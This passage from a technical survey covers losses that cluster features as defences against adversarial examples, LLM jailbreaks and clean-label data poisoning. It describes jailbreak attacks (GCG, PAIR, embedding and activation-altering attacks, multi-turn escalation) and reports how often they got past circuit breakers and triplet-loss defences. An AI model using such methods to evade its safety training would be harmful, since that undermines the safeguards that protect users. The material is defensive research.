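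They expected the collapse to help against adversarial examples too, and tested this with DeepFool on 100 images per network. From the first epoch without training errors to the last epoch, the change DeepFool needed to fool the network, as a fraction of the image's norm, grew by a median of 0.0252. The mean increase was 0.2452, so a few networks account for most of the improvement. This increase also doesn't show that a network can withstand a stronger attack of a fixed size.

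Su and colleagues ran such an attack, ten steps of PGD at 8/255, on a VGG network and a ResNet-18, each trained three times on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The attack moved features from one corner of the simplex to another, but Gaussian noise of the same size did not. The attack was untargeted and only raised the loss for the true class, which does not require features to end up near another class's mean. They still landed close to the direction of a wrong class's mean.

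An attack can change a classifier's output much more than random noise of the same size, partly because images have so many dimensions. Let $g$ be the gradient of one class's lead over another with respect to the 3,072 colour values. To a first approximation, noise of size ε in each value changes the lead by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, because most of its effects cancel out. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that all the effects add up, which changes the lead by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, up to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as much.

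Su and colleagues also looked at where in the network the damage arises. In the early layers of ordinary networks, attacked images clustered as tightly as clean ones. A classifier that used the nearest class mean in an early layer still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly. This suggests that the disturbance grows as it passes through the network. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so moderate stretching in each layer can compound. Stretching a distance by a factor of 1.3 in each of 18 layers multiplies it by about 112. The early-layer result isn't evidence of a usable defence, because the attack targeted the full network and not the early layer.

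Adversarial training affects both this stretching and the positions of the classes. The stable simplex it produced formed gradually. Early in training, as the clean clusters formed and the attacks began to succeed, the class means of the attacked images drifted away from those of the clean images. The two sets of means came together later. On test images, the features collapsed even less than after ordinary training.

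Later theory derives the simplex from simplified models of training, many of which treat the features as free variables and leave out the network that computes them from images. Su and colleagues point out that such a model cannot describe what happens when the input changes. The simplex is also not inevitable. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) notes that the predicted arrangement depends on the constraints, the regularisation and how evenly the data cover the classes. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points to models in which arrangements with fewer dimensions do better. Researchers still use equal angles as a defence, for example in *3D-ANC* (2025), which applies them to recognising three-dimensional point clouds.

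### What the clustering guarantee covers

The bound $m/L$ also provides the best argument for separation losses. If $L$ stays the same, a wider gap guarantees robustness to a larger change. Alfarra and colleagues base a training method on this, called ClusTR. It first trains a network with cross-entropy, then removes the last layer and fine-tunes the features with an existing clustering loss, the Magnet Loss. With one cluster per class, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

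$$\Big[\alpha + \frac{\|f-\mu_y\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sum_{k \neq y} e^{-\|f-\mu_k\|^2/2\sigma^2}\Big]_+$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is roughly the average squared distance between a feature and its own centre, and α sets the margin. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ prevents the network from lowering the loss by rescaling all its features. But the loss acts only on the feature positions that determine $m$. It does not penalise $L$, which may rise during training and cancel the gain in $m$.

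Alfarra and colleagues calculated guaranteed distances only for small three-layer networks on synthetic data with two classes, using a tight estimate of $L$. For real images they relied on PGD, with 100 steps and ten random starts at 8/255. They also combined ClusTR with a cheap version of TRADES that makes its training attacks in one step. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | SVHN, clean | SVHN, PGD |
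|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01 | 0.00 | 98.38 | 0.00 |
| Fast adversarial training | 85.96 | 46.19 | 86.98 | 46.06 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 91.63 | 55.28 |
| Magnet Loss | 83.14 | 22.54 | 91.95 | 38.59 |
| ClusTR | 87.34 | 47.76 | 94.28 | 50.77 |
| One-step TRADES | 81.07 | 43.42 | 86.36 | 42.24 |
| ClusTR with one-step TRADES | 91.03 | 74.04 | 95.06 | 84.75 |

ClusTR alone appears slightly more robust than fast adversarial training, although it never trains on attacked images. The combined method appears more robust still, but its CIFAR-10 score is hard to believe because it would put a ResNet-18 from 2020 slightly ahead of the current leader on RobustBench, which scores 73.71% under AutoAttack. The combined method also kept 71.45% accuracy on SVHN when the attack could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its range.

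The attack may well have lacked a usable gradient, because it raised the cross-entropy computed from the distances divided by $2\sigma^2$, and tight clusters make $\sigma^2$ small. If a feature is at its own centre and every rival centre is 20σ away, each rival's logit is 200 lower. Large logit gaps like this hid the weakness of the Max-Mahalanobis defence. An adaptive attack that raised the Magnet Loss instead lowered the combined method's accuracy to 66.52% on CIFAR-10 and 78.79% on SVHN. But as defined, this loss is zero for an image that meets its margin, so it gives an attack no gradient there. Neither attack targeted each rival centre in turn. Alfarra and colleagues claim robustness only to PGD and acknowledge that other attacks may succeed.

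A more recent guarantee leaves out the division by $L$ altogether. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, reserve a separate block of the feature vector for each class. With 512 numbers and 100 classes, each class gets five. Training adds a penalty on the squared values outside the block of the true class, which pushes the classes towards perpendicular directions. Their "certified robustness" result says that a disturbance smaller than

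$$\min_{k \neq y} \frac{w_y \cdot f}{\|w_y - w_k\|}$$

cannot change the answer if the feature and weight vectors lie entirely within their blocks. The disturbance is a change to the feature, so the result guarantees nothing about changes to the image.

The experiments with CCAR fit this limitation. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CCAR beat cross-entropy under Gaussian noise and a one-step attack, but the two did about equally well under 20-step PGD. CCAR helped most clearly when training labels were wrong. When 90% of the CIFAR-100 labels were noisy, a simple classifier on CCAR's features reached 74.21% accuracy, compared with 52.74% for cross-entropy.

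### Measuring the margin in the image

Another approach is to enlarge the input margin itself. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, do this by making DeepFool part of training. For a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of a score $F$, DeepFool treats $F$ as a straight line near the image and steps to where that line reaches zero. The length of the step is

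$$\frac{|F(x)|}{\|\nabla F(x)\|}$$

This is again a gap divided by a sensitivity, now measured at the image, so multiplying $F$ by ten doesn't change it. DeepFool repeats the step until the predicted class changes, and the length of the total change Δ is an estimate of the input margin.

The training loss adds a term $e^{-c\|\Delta\|}$ for correctly classified images, which falls as the margin grows. This term applies only to the image with the smallest margin in its class, and only if that margin is among the smallest fifth in the batch. Misclassified images get a term $e^{d\|\Delta\|}$, which pulls them towards the boundary of their true class. Here $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. Training also has to account for how the weights affect $\nabla F$. If it treats this gradient as a constant, it can raise the score but does not directly lower the sensitivity. On MNIST, a small network had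 an error rate of 1.79% without the extra terms, 1.46% with the gradient held constant and 0.90% with the full method.

The estimated margins grew on every network in these comparisons:

| Dataset and network | Input margin | Error rate, clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.07 → 2.21 | 0.87 → 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.16 → 0.24 | 14.93 → 13.87 |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 0.21 → 0.30 | 10.39 → 9.87 |
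| CIFAR-10, the L-Softmax architecture | 0.15 → 0.29 | 6.25 → 5.85 |

Yan and colleagues mainly wanted better accuracy on clean images. They measured the margin with the same attack that they used in training, so a stronger attack could find smaller changes that fool the network. Even the measured CIFAR-10 margins are far below the Euclidean change of up to 1.74 that an attack at 8/255 can make, if colour values run from 0 to 1.

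Yan et al. also describe three methods that target the sensitivity more directly. Sokolić et al. penalise the size of the feature's derivatives with respect to the image. An et al. build networks that cannot increase distances, so a gap at the output guarantees one at least as large at the input. Elsayed et al. enlarge a one-step estimate of the input margin while treating the gradient as a constant. Yan et al. argue that the approximations in all three methods limit their effect in practice.

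### Aligning noisy and clean features

Nguyen and colleagues limit how far features move under random noise. Their loss has three main parts. The first pulls clean features to within 0.5 of their class centre. The second keeps each centre at least 5 from every decision boundary. If training fully meets both demands, every clean training feature lies at least 4.5 from any boundary. The third adds Gaussian noise to the images and pulls the resulting features to within 0.5 of the same centres. Unlike stability training, an older method, it does not require a noisy image to match its own clean version.

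They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 0.06, or about 15/255. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation of the test noise at the top:

| Training method | No noise | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.73 | 87.73 | 64.93 |
| Noisy images only | 89.64 | 89.99 | 89.81 |
| Stability training | 91.13 | 91.26 | 89.12 |
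| Discriminative loss with noise | 92.67 | 92.61 | 91.15 |

The new loss keeps almost all the clean accuracy that the other noise-based methods give up. At 16/255, most of the gain comes from training on noise, and the loss adds about 1.3 points. On a set of road photographs with random patches covering part of each image, training with the new loss reached 94.05% accuracy, compared with 89.89% for ordinary training and 80.99% for stability training.

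None of these tests includes an adversarial attack. Nguyen and colleagues do offer a theoretical link to sensitivity, through the curvature of the cross-entropy loss around an image. If the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures along its principal directions, then approximately

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \le \frac{8}{\sigma^4}\Big(\eta\,w^2 r^2 + 4(1-\eta)K^2\Big)$$

where η is the probability that noise of size σ moves the feature by at most $r$, $w$ is the length of the longest weight vector, and $K$ is the largest possible size of a logit. Features that stay put under noise therefore limit the curvature. The limit is loose, however. With σ = 0.06 and η, $w$ and $r$ all equal to 1, it is about 617,000. It also says nothing about the slope of the loss, which an attack can follow even where the curvature is zero.

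## Triplet losses that separate harmful and harmless requests in language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer them anyway. Some defences retrain the model so that harmful content no longer produces the internal activations that led to a harmful answer. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) does this using a triplet loss, with harmful and harmless content as the two classes.

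### From image classes to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Each layer represents each token as a vector, called its activations. Activations correspond to the features of an image classifier, but a language model has no final layer that sorts them into "harmful" and "harmless". They determine the model's next token, so moving them changes its answer.

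Simko and colleagues train on requests paired with answers. A pair is harmful if it breaks the developer's rules and the answer is correct and informative. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy, so every text has activations from both the original and the trained model. In Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, they use the activations from layers 20 to 31, roughly the last third of the network.

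The new activations of harmless text should stay near their old positions, while those of harmful text should move away from theirs. The two classes should also lie far apart. All harmful texts should have similar activations, so that the model gives them a uniform reply, such as a refusal, instead of a detailed answer.

### The two triplets

Write $b$ and $b'$ for the old and new activations of a harmless text, $h$ and $h'$ for those of a harmful text, and $\bar h'$ for the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. The loss has one triplet term for each class:

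$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \big[d(b', b) - d(b', \bar h') + m_b\big]_+$$

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \big[d(h', \bar h') - d(h', h) + m_h\big]_+$$

The anchor in both terms is the new activation. For harmless text, the positive is the old activation of the same text and the negative is the harmful average. For harmful text, the positive is the harmful average and the negative is the old activation.

The distance $d$ mixes Euclidean and cosine distance, and the margins are $m_b = 500$ and $m_h = 1500$. If a harmless text has moved 20 units from its old position and lies 400 units from the harmful average, its loss is 20 − 400 + 500 = 120. If a harmful text lies 100 units from the harmful average and has moved 900 units from its old position, its loss is 100 − 900 + 1500 = 700.

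Part of the aim here is to collapse the harmful class to one point, whereas a face recognition network that gives every photograph the same feature has failed. The frozen activations keep the harmless class from collapsing too, and they prevent the network from meeting the margins by scaling up all its activations. As with images, the margins do not limit how far a changed input can move the activations.

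A third term compares the next-token probabilities of the two models on harmless text. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The full loss is

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{harmless}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{harmful}} + 0.9\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

This term matters because a small shift in activations can change the wording of an answer. Simko and colleagues trained for 1,100 steps using 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples.

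### Generating hard harmful examples

A model that already refuses plain harmful requests may produce few of the activations that lead to a harmful answer. Simko and colleagues therefore also train a version with adversarial hard negatives. They insert a small linear module after a randomly chosen layer between 0 and 20 and train it to make the model produce the harmful answer. The resulting activations in later layers make up 30% of the harmful examples, and the rest come from unmodified text. They replace the module with a new one on a new layer every 30 steps.

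This is adversarial training with the attack applied inside the network instead of to its input. The term "hard negative" is imprecise, since each generated example is an anchor in the harmful triplet and enters the harmless triplet only through the average. Mao and colleagues likewise used the attacked image as the anchor.

### Circuit breakers and RepBend

The method grew out of circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and others published in 2024. Its loss is

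$$\alpha\,\|b - b'\|^2 + \beta\,\big[\cos(h, h')\big]_+$$

The first term keeps harmless activations in place, and the second turns harmful ones until they are at right angles to their old direction. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so the second term equals $[1 - d_{\cos}(h', h)]_+$, which is a triplet loss with a margin of 1 and no positive. The first term is a triplet loss with no negative. Circuit breakers therefore don't gather the harmful activations together or push the two classes apart.

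RepBend, from 2025, uses Euclidean distance to push harmful activations away from their old positions, and it rewards similarity among those activations. It still has no term that separates harmful from harmless text. Simko and colleagues present it as another special case, but the match is looser because it requires a margin too large for the network to meet. Their proof also replaces the average similarity between pairs with the distance to the average, which has the same optimum but a different gradient. Because RepBend has no finite margin, its loss can fall without limit, like the prototype conformity loss, so training has to stop at the right moment.

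### Results on Llama and Mistral

Simko and colleagues tested three white-box attacks. GCG searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the request, makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. REINFORCE-GCG instead optimises for how harmful the model's own answers are. The embedding attack alters the vectors that represent the input tokens, which a user cannot do by typing text. It is the most similar of the three to PGD on images.

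The evaluation used two automated judges. The HarmBench judge gives a yes or no, and often counts an answer as harmful because of its opening words even if the rest is nonsense. StrongREJECT scores harmfulness, and scores above 0.5 count as successes. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B in per cent, using the HarmBench judge for the first two attacks.

| Model | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Embedding, HarmBench | Embedding, StrongREJECT |
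|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.25 | 52.50 | 100.00 | 90.24 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.86 | 13.75 | 90.24 | 29.27 |
| RepBend | 2.86 | 11.25 | 73.17 | 39.02 |
| Triplet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 65.85 | 12.20 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 0.00 | 3.75 | 75.61 | 4.88 |

Both triplet models beat the earlier defences on the two prompt attacks. Against the embedding attack, the result depends heavily on the judge. The model trained with hard negatives began to comply with about three quarters of the requests but gave a usable harmful answer to only 4.88%. The embedding test covered 41 requests, so the two triplet models differ by only three requests under StrongREJECT (five against two).

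Triplet training barely changed general ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 75.36% to 74.30% with the triplet loss and to 74.91% with hard negatives. The published RepBend model scored only 49.05% and sometimes began producing meaningless syllables partway through a calculation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, both triplet models stayed within 0.4 points of the original.

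The defence was much weaker on Mistral 7B. When scored with StrongREJECT, the embedding attack succeeded on 34.15% of requests against the triplet model, compared with 41.46% against circuit breakers and 92.68% against the original model. When scored with the HarmBench judge, however, the attack succeeded more often against the triplet model (97.56%) than against circuit breakers (85.37%).

When the loss for Llama included neither the pull towards the harmful average nor the separation from harmless text, the embedding attack succeeded on 9 of the 41 requests, as scored by StrongREJECT. Adding the pull cut this to 3, and adding the separation as well raised it to 5. Most of the gain therefore came from making the harmful class compact, much as compactness helped more than separation in the angular defences for images.

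Simko and colleagues consider the separation term more important, based on a different measure. They translated harmful texts into five languages or capitalised letters at random, then compared how far the defence had moved the altered texts with how far it had moved the originals. The worst-case ratio was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.78 without the separation term and 0.80 with it. The separation term therefore added only 0.02, and the measure does not involve an attack.

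### Testing without a perturbation limit

Researchers can test every image defence at the same perturbation limit, but text has no comparable limit. An attacker can reword a request completely, lengthen it or spread it over a conversation while still asking for the same thing. A success rate therefore applies only to the attack tested and the effort put into it.

The embedding attack can succeed much more often when the attacker tries several settings. Simko and colleagues ran it with six settings and kept the most harmful answer to each request. Against circuit breakers, no single setting succeeded on more than 12.20% of requests, as scored by StrongREJECT, but the six together succeeded on 29.27%. Against RepBend, single settings succeeded on 2% to 20% of requests, and the six together on 39.02%. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more settings might also raise the success rates against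 the triplet models.

Compute limits how thorough such tests can be. One REINFORCE-GCG attack on one request takes about two GPU-hours, so the tests used 80 requests, whereas AutoAttack runs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training with hard negatives took up to 12 hours on one H200 graphics card, which may make the method difficult to apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Retests in 2026

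Two groups retested the method in September 2026 while proposing rival defences. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, used the released Llama models and averaged three judges. Besides GCG, they ran PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary words. They also tested attacks that alter the model's activations to remove its tendency to refuse, which is possible when the weights are public. The figures are attack success rates in per cent:

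| Model | Direct request | GCG | PAIR | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 27.7 | 55.1 | 85.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.3 | 3.8 | 32.1 | 1.1 |
| RepBend | 0.0 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 4.8 |
| Triplet | 0.0 | 0.4 | 39.8 | 18.1 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 25.6 | 22.2 | 43.6 | 7.7 |

The plain triplet model still resisted GCG, but rewritten requests succeeded about 40% of the time. It also no longer outperformed the older defences, since circuit breakers did better against both PAIR and altered activations.

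The version with hard negatives did far worse than in the original tests. It gave harmful answers to 25.6% of harmful requests made without an attack, nearly seven times the original model's rate. Under GCG and two other prompt attacks, its rate was between 20% and 23%, so those attacks did not raise it. The training may have damaged the model's ordinary refusals. Some of the answers may also start by complying and then become incoherent, which some judges count as harmful.

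Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, retrained the triplet defence themselves. GCG attacks optimised on the defended model succeeded on 0% of requests for Llama and 5% for Mistral, down from 5% and 77%. But on harmless prompts that look harmful, the defended Llama garbled 28.4% of its answers and the defended Mistral 33.6%, whereas the undefended models garbled none. Mistral's MMLU score also fell from 57.8% to about 25.5%, roughly what guessing among four options would give.

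The released Llama model does not show this damage. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, it scored 67.7% on MMLU, against 68.1% for the original, and complied with 98% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained the models with different settings. For Llama, they used a learning rate ten times higher than the published one. For Mistral, the code's default settings garbled every answer, so they switched to the paper's settings, although they list margins of 2 and 3 where the paper gives 500 and 1500. The method seems to need careful tuning for each model.

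None of these tests used an attack designed specifically against the triplet loss. The Max-Mahalanobis defence was defeated by an attack designed against it, and results for two defences related to the triplet loss, RepBend and circuit breakers, also give reason for caution. Muhamed and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that measures the defended model again after each change, and its highest success rate was 58% against RepBend and 75% against circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler had already shown in 2024 that embedding attacks bypass circuit breakers.

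Circuit breakers are also vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that an automated attack that escalates over several turns succeeded against them in 54.2% of attempts. Zou and others had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. The automated scoring was not always reliable, but the researchers reproduced five successes by hand.

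### Requests near the border

The border between harmful and harmless requests is unclear, unlike the border between CIFAR-10 classes such as frog and ship. For example, a question about a drug's health effects shares most of its vocabulary with a request for help making the drug. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *X-Boundary* that after training with circuit breakers, a model refused some harmless requests near this border, whose activations were still mixed in with those of harmful requests.

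Their loss keeps the two terms of circuit breakers and adds one for separation. Training moves most harmful activations towards those of refusals, so the new term turns the refusal activations until they are at right angles to those of borderline harmless text. They trained both methods on multi-turn examples. The table gives the success rate of one multi-turn attack and the share of harmless requests refused on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, both in per cent:

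| Model | Defence | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 58.5 | 8.0 |
| | Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 76.0 | 1.7 |
| | Circuit breakers | 15.5 | 34.0 |
| | X-Boundary | 17.5 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 70.0 | 4.3 |
| | Circuit breakers | 15.0 | 55.0 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.0 | 10.3 |

Separation removed most of the extra refusals but did not make the models harder to attack. On PHTest, another over-refusal test, Llama still refused 28.7% of harmless requests, about twice its original rate, compared with 52.0% under circuit breakers.

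Later work uses separation mainly for this purpose. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a contrastive loss with a margin to a middle layer to separate requests that only seem toxic from requests that are toxic. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar loss at the final layer, where the activations directly determine the next token.

Other methods use contrastive losses to strengthen refusals. *SafeInt* (2025) pulls the activations of jailbreak prompts towards those of plainly unsafe requests, which the model already refuses. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to models that reason in writing before they answer. It separates safe, unsafe and "rethink" states in the reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to steer the model towards the safe ones.

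A defence can also leave the language model unchanged and screen its prompts. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trains a separate text encoder so that two harmful prompts, or two harmless ones, are more similar than a harmful and a harmless prompt. This method is closer to the image classifiers because it outputs a class, and its mistakes cannot garble the language model's answers.

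## Clean-label poisoning and losses that make it harder

The best-known clean-label poisoning attacks move the features of training images, so wider gaps between classes might stop them. Researchers have tested separation losses against these attacks much less than against adversarial examples. The most direct test, from 2020, found that poisons stood out as unusual in a network trained with the Gaussian-mixture loss, but it did not measure how often the attack still succeeded.

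### Feature collision

The poisoned frog whose feature nearly matches an aeroplane's is the product of a method called feature collision. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi and colleagues compute the poison from the target image $t$ (the aeroplane) and the base image $b$ (the frog) as

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

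where $f$ gives the penultimate feature and β sets the balance between the feature term and the pixel term. The algorithm starts from the frog. It alternates between a gradient step that brings the feature closer to $f(t)$ and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back to $b$.

Training on the poison shifts the boundary, which usually puts the real aeroplane on the frog side too. The attack is strongest in transfer learning, where the victim freezes a network that somebody else has trained and trains only a new last layer. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier of dogs and fish 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison among 1,801 training images. Every attack succeeded, while accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The poison turned the boundary by an average of 23 degrees. The attacks always succeeded partly because the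 last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

A single poison fails if the victim also retrains the earlier layers. The network learns to give the poison a frog-like feature, while the aeroplane's feature stays among those of other aeroplanes and the boundary hardly moves. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base images. The network could no longer easily separate the target from the poisons, so retraining moved the target's feature into the base class along with the poisons' features. The attack worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the base images were dogs.

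### Why a small pixel change has to bridge the classes

The poison is itself an adversarial example, so the Lipschitz bound for test-time attacks applies here too. After a pixel change δ, the poison's distance from the target in feature space is at least

$$\|f(b) - f(t)\| - L\,\|\delta\|$$

The two images cannot collide in feature space if their features start more than $L\|\delta\|$ apart, where $L$ is the network's sensitivity. As with adversarial examples, a separation loss helps only if it widens this gap by a larger factor than it raises $L$.

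### Surrounding the target

An exact collision is also hard to achieve on a network that the attacker cannot inspect, because each network has its own feature space. Matching hundreds of feature values at once often leaves visible traces of the target in the poison as well. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore replaced the collision with a looser condition. Their convex-polytope attack uses several poisons and requires only that the target's feature be a weighted average of theirs:

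$$f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

Suppose the target's feature is at (0, 0) and the poisons' features are at (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (0, −2). The target is the average of the poisons, although each poison is at least 2 units away from it. Any linear last layer that puts all three poisons in one class must also put the target in that class, because the region it assigns to a class is convex and so contains the average of any points in it.

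Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitute networks to make five poisons, added the poisons to a set of 500 training images, and tested them on eight other networks. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time, while the convex-polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of the networks.

Even under this condition, a small pixel change must move at least one poison across the gap between the classes in feature space. A weighted average can't lie farther in any direction than the farthest of its points, so at least one poison must get as far as the target along the line from the frogs to the aeroplane.

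The convex-polytope attack stops improving once the target is inside the shape formed by the poisons, so the target often ends up near the edge. On a slightly different network, the target may fall outside the shape. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives all the poisons equal weights, which pushes the target to the centre. This also avoids the slow search for weights, cutting the time to make five poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47.

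On a benchmark that limits pixel changes to 8/255, the bullseye attack succeeded 85% of the time in transfer learning on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the frozen network, compared with 33% for the convex-polytope attack and 22% for feature collision. When the victim used the same architecture with different weights, the rates fell to 10%, 7% and 6%. All three were below 3% when the victim trained from scratch.

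Gradient matching, an attack designed for training from scratch, succeeded 26% of the time in that last setting. It crafts poisons so that training on them moves the network's weights in roughly the direction that would make the network misclassify the target. The poisons need not lie near the target in feature space, so the argument for wider gaps between classes applies less directly.

### Filtering by likelihood

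In *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss*, Yaseen, Aadil and Sargsyan directly test a separation loss as a defence. The victim downloads training data that may contain poisons and a network pre-trained with the Gaussian-mixture loss, which gathers the features of each class in a round cloud around a learned mean. Before fine-tuning, the victim drops every image whose feature is too unlikely under its labelled class. A poison labelled "frog" with an aeroplane's feature lies far from the frog mean, so it should be dropped.

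They pre-trained two networks each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, one with the Gaussian-mixture loss and one with softmax. They used the test images as fine-tuning data. For each experiment, they made 100 poisons by feature collision, each with a randomly chosen base and target. On MNIST, most poisons had a low likelihood and most clean images had a high one. Poisons made against the Gaussian-mixture network also had more visible flaws than those made against the softmax network.

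These results are only weak evidence that the filter works. Yaseen and colleagues present plots and example images but do not report how often the attack succeeded after filtering and fine-tuning. They acknowledge that their CIFAR-10 model did not converge, and none of the example poisons for that dataset were made against a softmax network. The MNIST network's penultimate layer outputs two numbers, far fewer than usual.

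The visible flaws may also partly reflect the scale of the features. Yaseen and colleagues report a single value of β, 0.008. If the Gaussian-mixture loss spreads features over larger distances, the feature term in the attack outweighs the pixel term, and the algorithm makes larger pixel changes. An attacker could correct for this by raising β.

Their attacker also did not try to evade the filter, for instance by adding a penalty that keeps each poison close to the frog mean. The filter would still limit such an attacker. If the classes form round clouds of equal size, it keeps only features within some distance $r$ of the frog mean. Any weighted average of those features also lies within $r$, so the surviving poisons can surround the target aeroplane only if it would itself pass the filter as a frog. However, poisons near the edge of the cloud could still shift the boundary, and retraining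 the earlier layers would change the features after the check, so only an experiment could show how much protection remains.

### Filters that leave the loss unchanged

Ordinary training already clusters features by class, so a filter for poisoned images may not need a special loss. In *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri and colleagues compare two such filters on CIFAR-10. Deep k-NN drops a training image if its label is not the most common one among the $k$ training images with the closest features. For example, it drops a poisoned frog image whose nearest neighbours are aeroplanes. The centroid filter computes the average feature of each class and drops a fixed share of the images, choosing those farthest from their class average.

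| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision | Centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | Centroid | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

Against feature collision, the centroid filter removed about 50 images per class, the same as the number of poisons, so each unusual clean image it removed from the poisoned class left a poison in the training set. Yaseen and colleagues did not compare their method with either filter, so it is unclear whether the Gaussian-mixture loss gives better results than ordinary features.

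Peri and colleagues also tried an adversarially trained network without a filter. It stopped 98.6% of the convex-polytope attacks, which fits the argument that sensitivity matters as much as the gap. But its test accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 93.9% for deep k-NN.

Adding poisons weakens both filters. Aghakhani and colleagues tested them in transfer learning with 50 training images per class. The figures are success rates for the bullseye attack in per cent:

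| Poisons | No filter | Deep k-NN, $k=10$ | Deep k-NN, $k=22$ | Centroid, 10% dropped | Centroid, 20% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 57.75 | 26.5 | 0.25 | 37.5 | 0.25 |

With ten poisons, the centroid filter still ranked the images correctly. When it dropped 10% of the data, all five images it removed from the poisoned class were poisons, but the other five poisons remained. With 25 poisons, the centroid moves toward them. Suppose clean ships lie at 0 on a line and poisons labelled "ship" lie at 10. If 5 of the 50 ship images are poisons, the average is at 1, and the poisons are clearly the outliers. If 25 are poisons, the average is at 5, equally far from both groups. In the experiment, dropping 40% of all the data lowered the success rate only from 75% to 70%. Removing clean images also gives the remaining poisons more influence.

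The Gaussian-mixture filter should avoid this problem because it learns the class means before the poisoned data arrives. The means then stay fixed no matter how many poisons the attacker adds to the fine-tuning data. Yaseen and colleagues did not test this advantage, which depends on clean pre-training data.

Deep k-NN doesn't rely on a centroid that poisons can shift, and it removed all the bullseye poisons once $k$ was about twice their number. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the class size. The filter can still fail if the poisons outnumber the images of the target's true class, because each poison's neighbours are then mostly other poisons. It is also less effective when the target belongs to none of the classes. With CIFAR-10 classes and photographs of flowers as targets, the attack still succeeded 66%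 of the time at $k = 50$.

### A defence tested only on altered inputs

*Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks* (Hassanin, Radwan and colleagues, 2020) describes its method as a defence against data poisoning but does not test it on poisoned training data. It reports accuracy on test images altered by PGD, C&W or a one-step attack. Some experiments also used adversarial training, in which the defender, not a poisoner, alters the training images.

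The polarised contrastive loss adds terms to cross-entropy that pull features towards their class centre, push them away from other centres and widen the angles between centres. The printed formula adds the separation terms instead of subtracting them, which is presumably a misprint, because lowering the loss would then bring the classes together. The method also adds layers meant to remove the perturbation from the features.

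The results are doubtful even as evidence about adversarial examples. With adversarial training, the full method scored 74.5% on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.03. That is slightly above the current RobustBench leader's score under AutoAttack at about the same perturbation limit. The paper's adversarially trained baseline scored 0.0%, although Mądry and colleagues had obtained 45.8% against a 20-step attack in 2017.

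### Newer evidence

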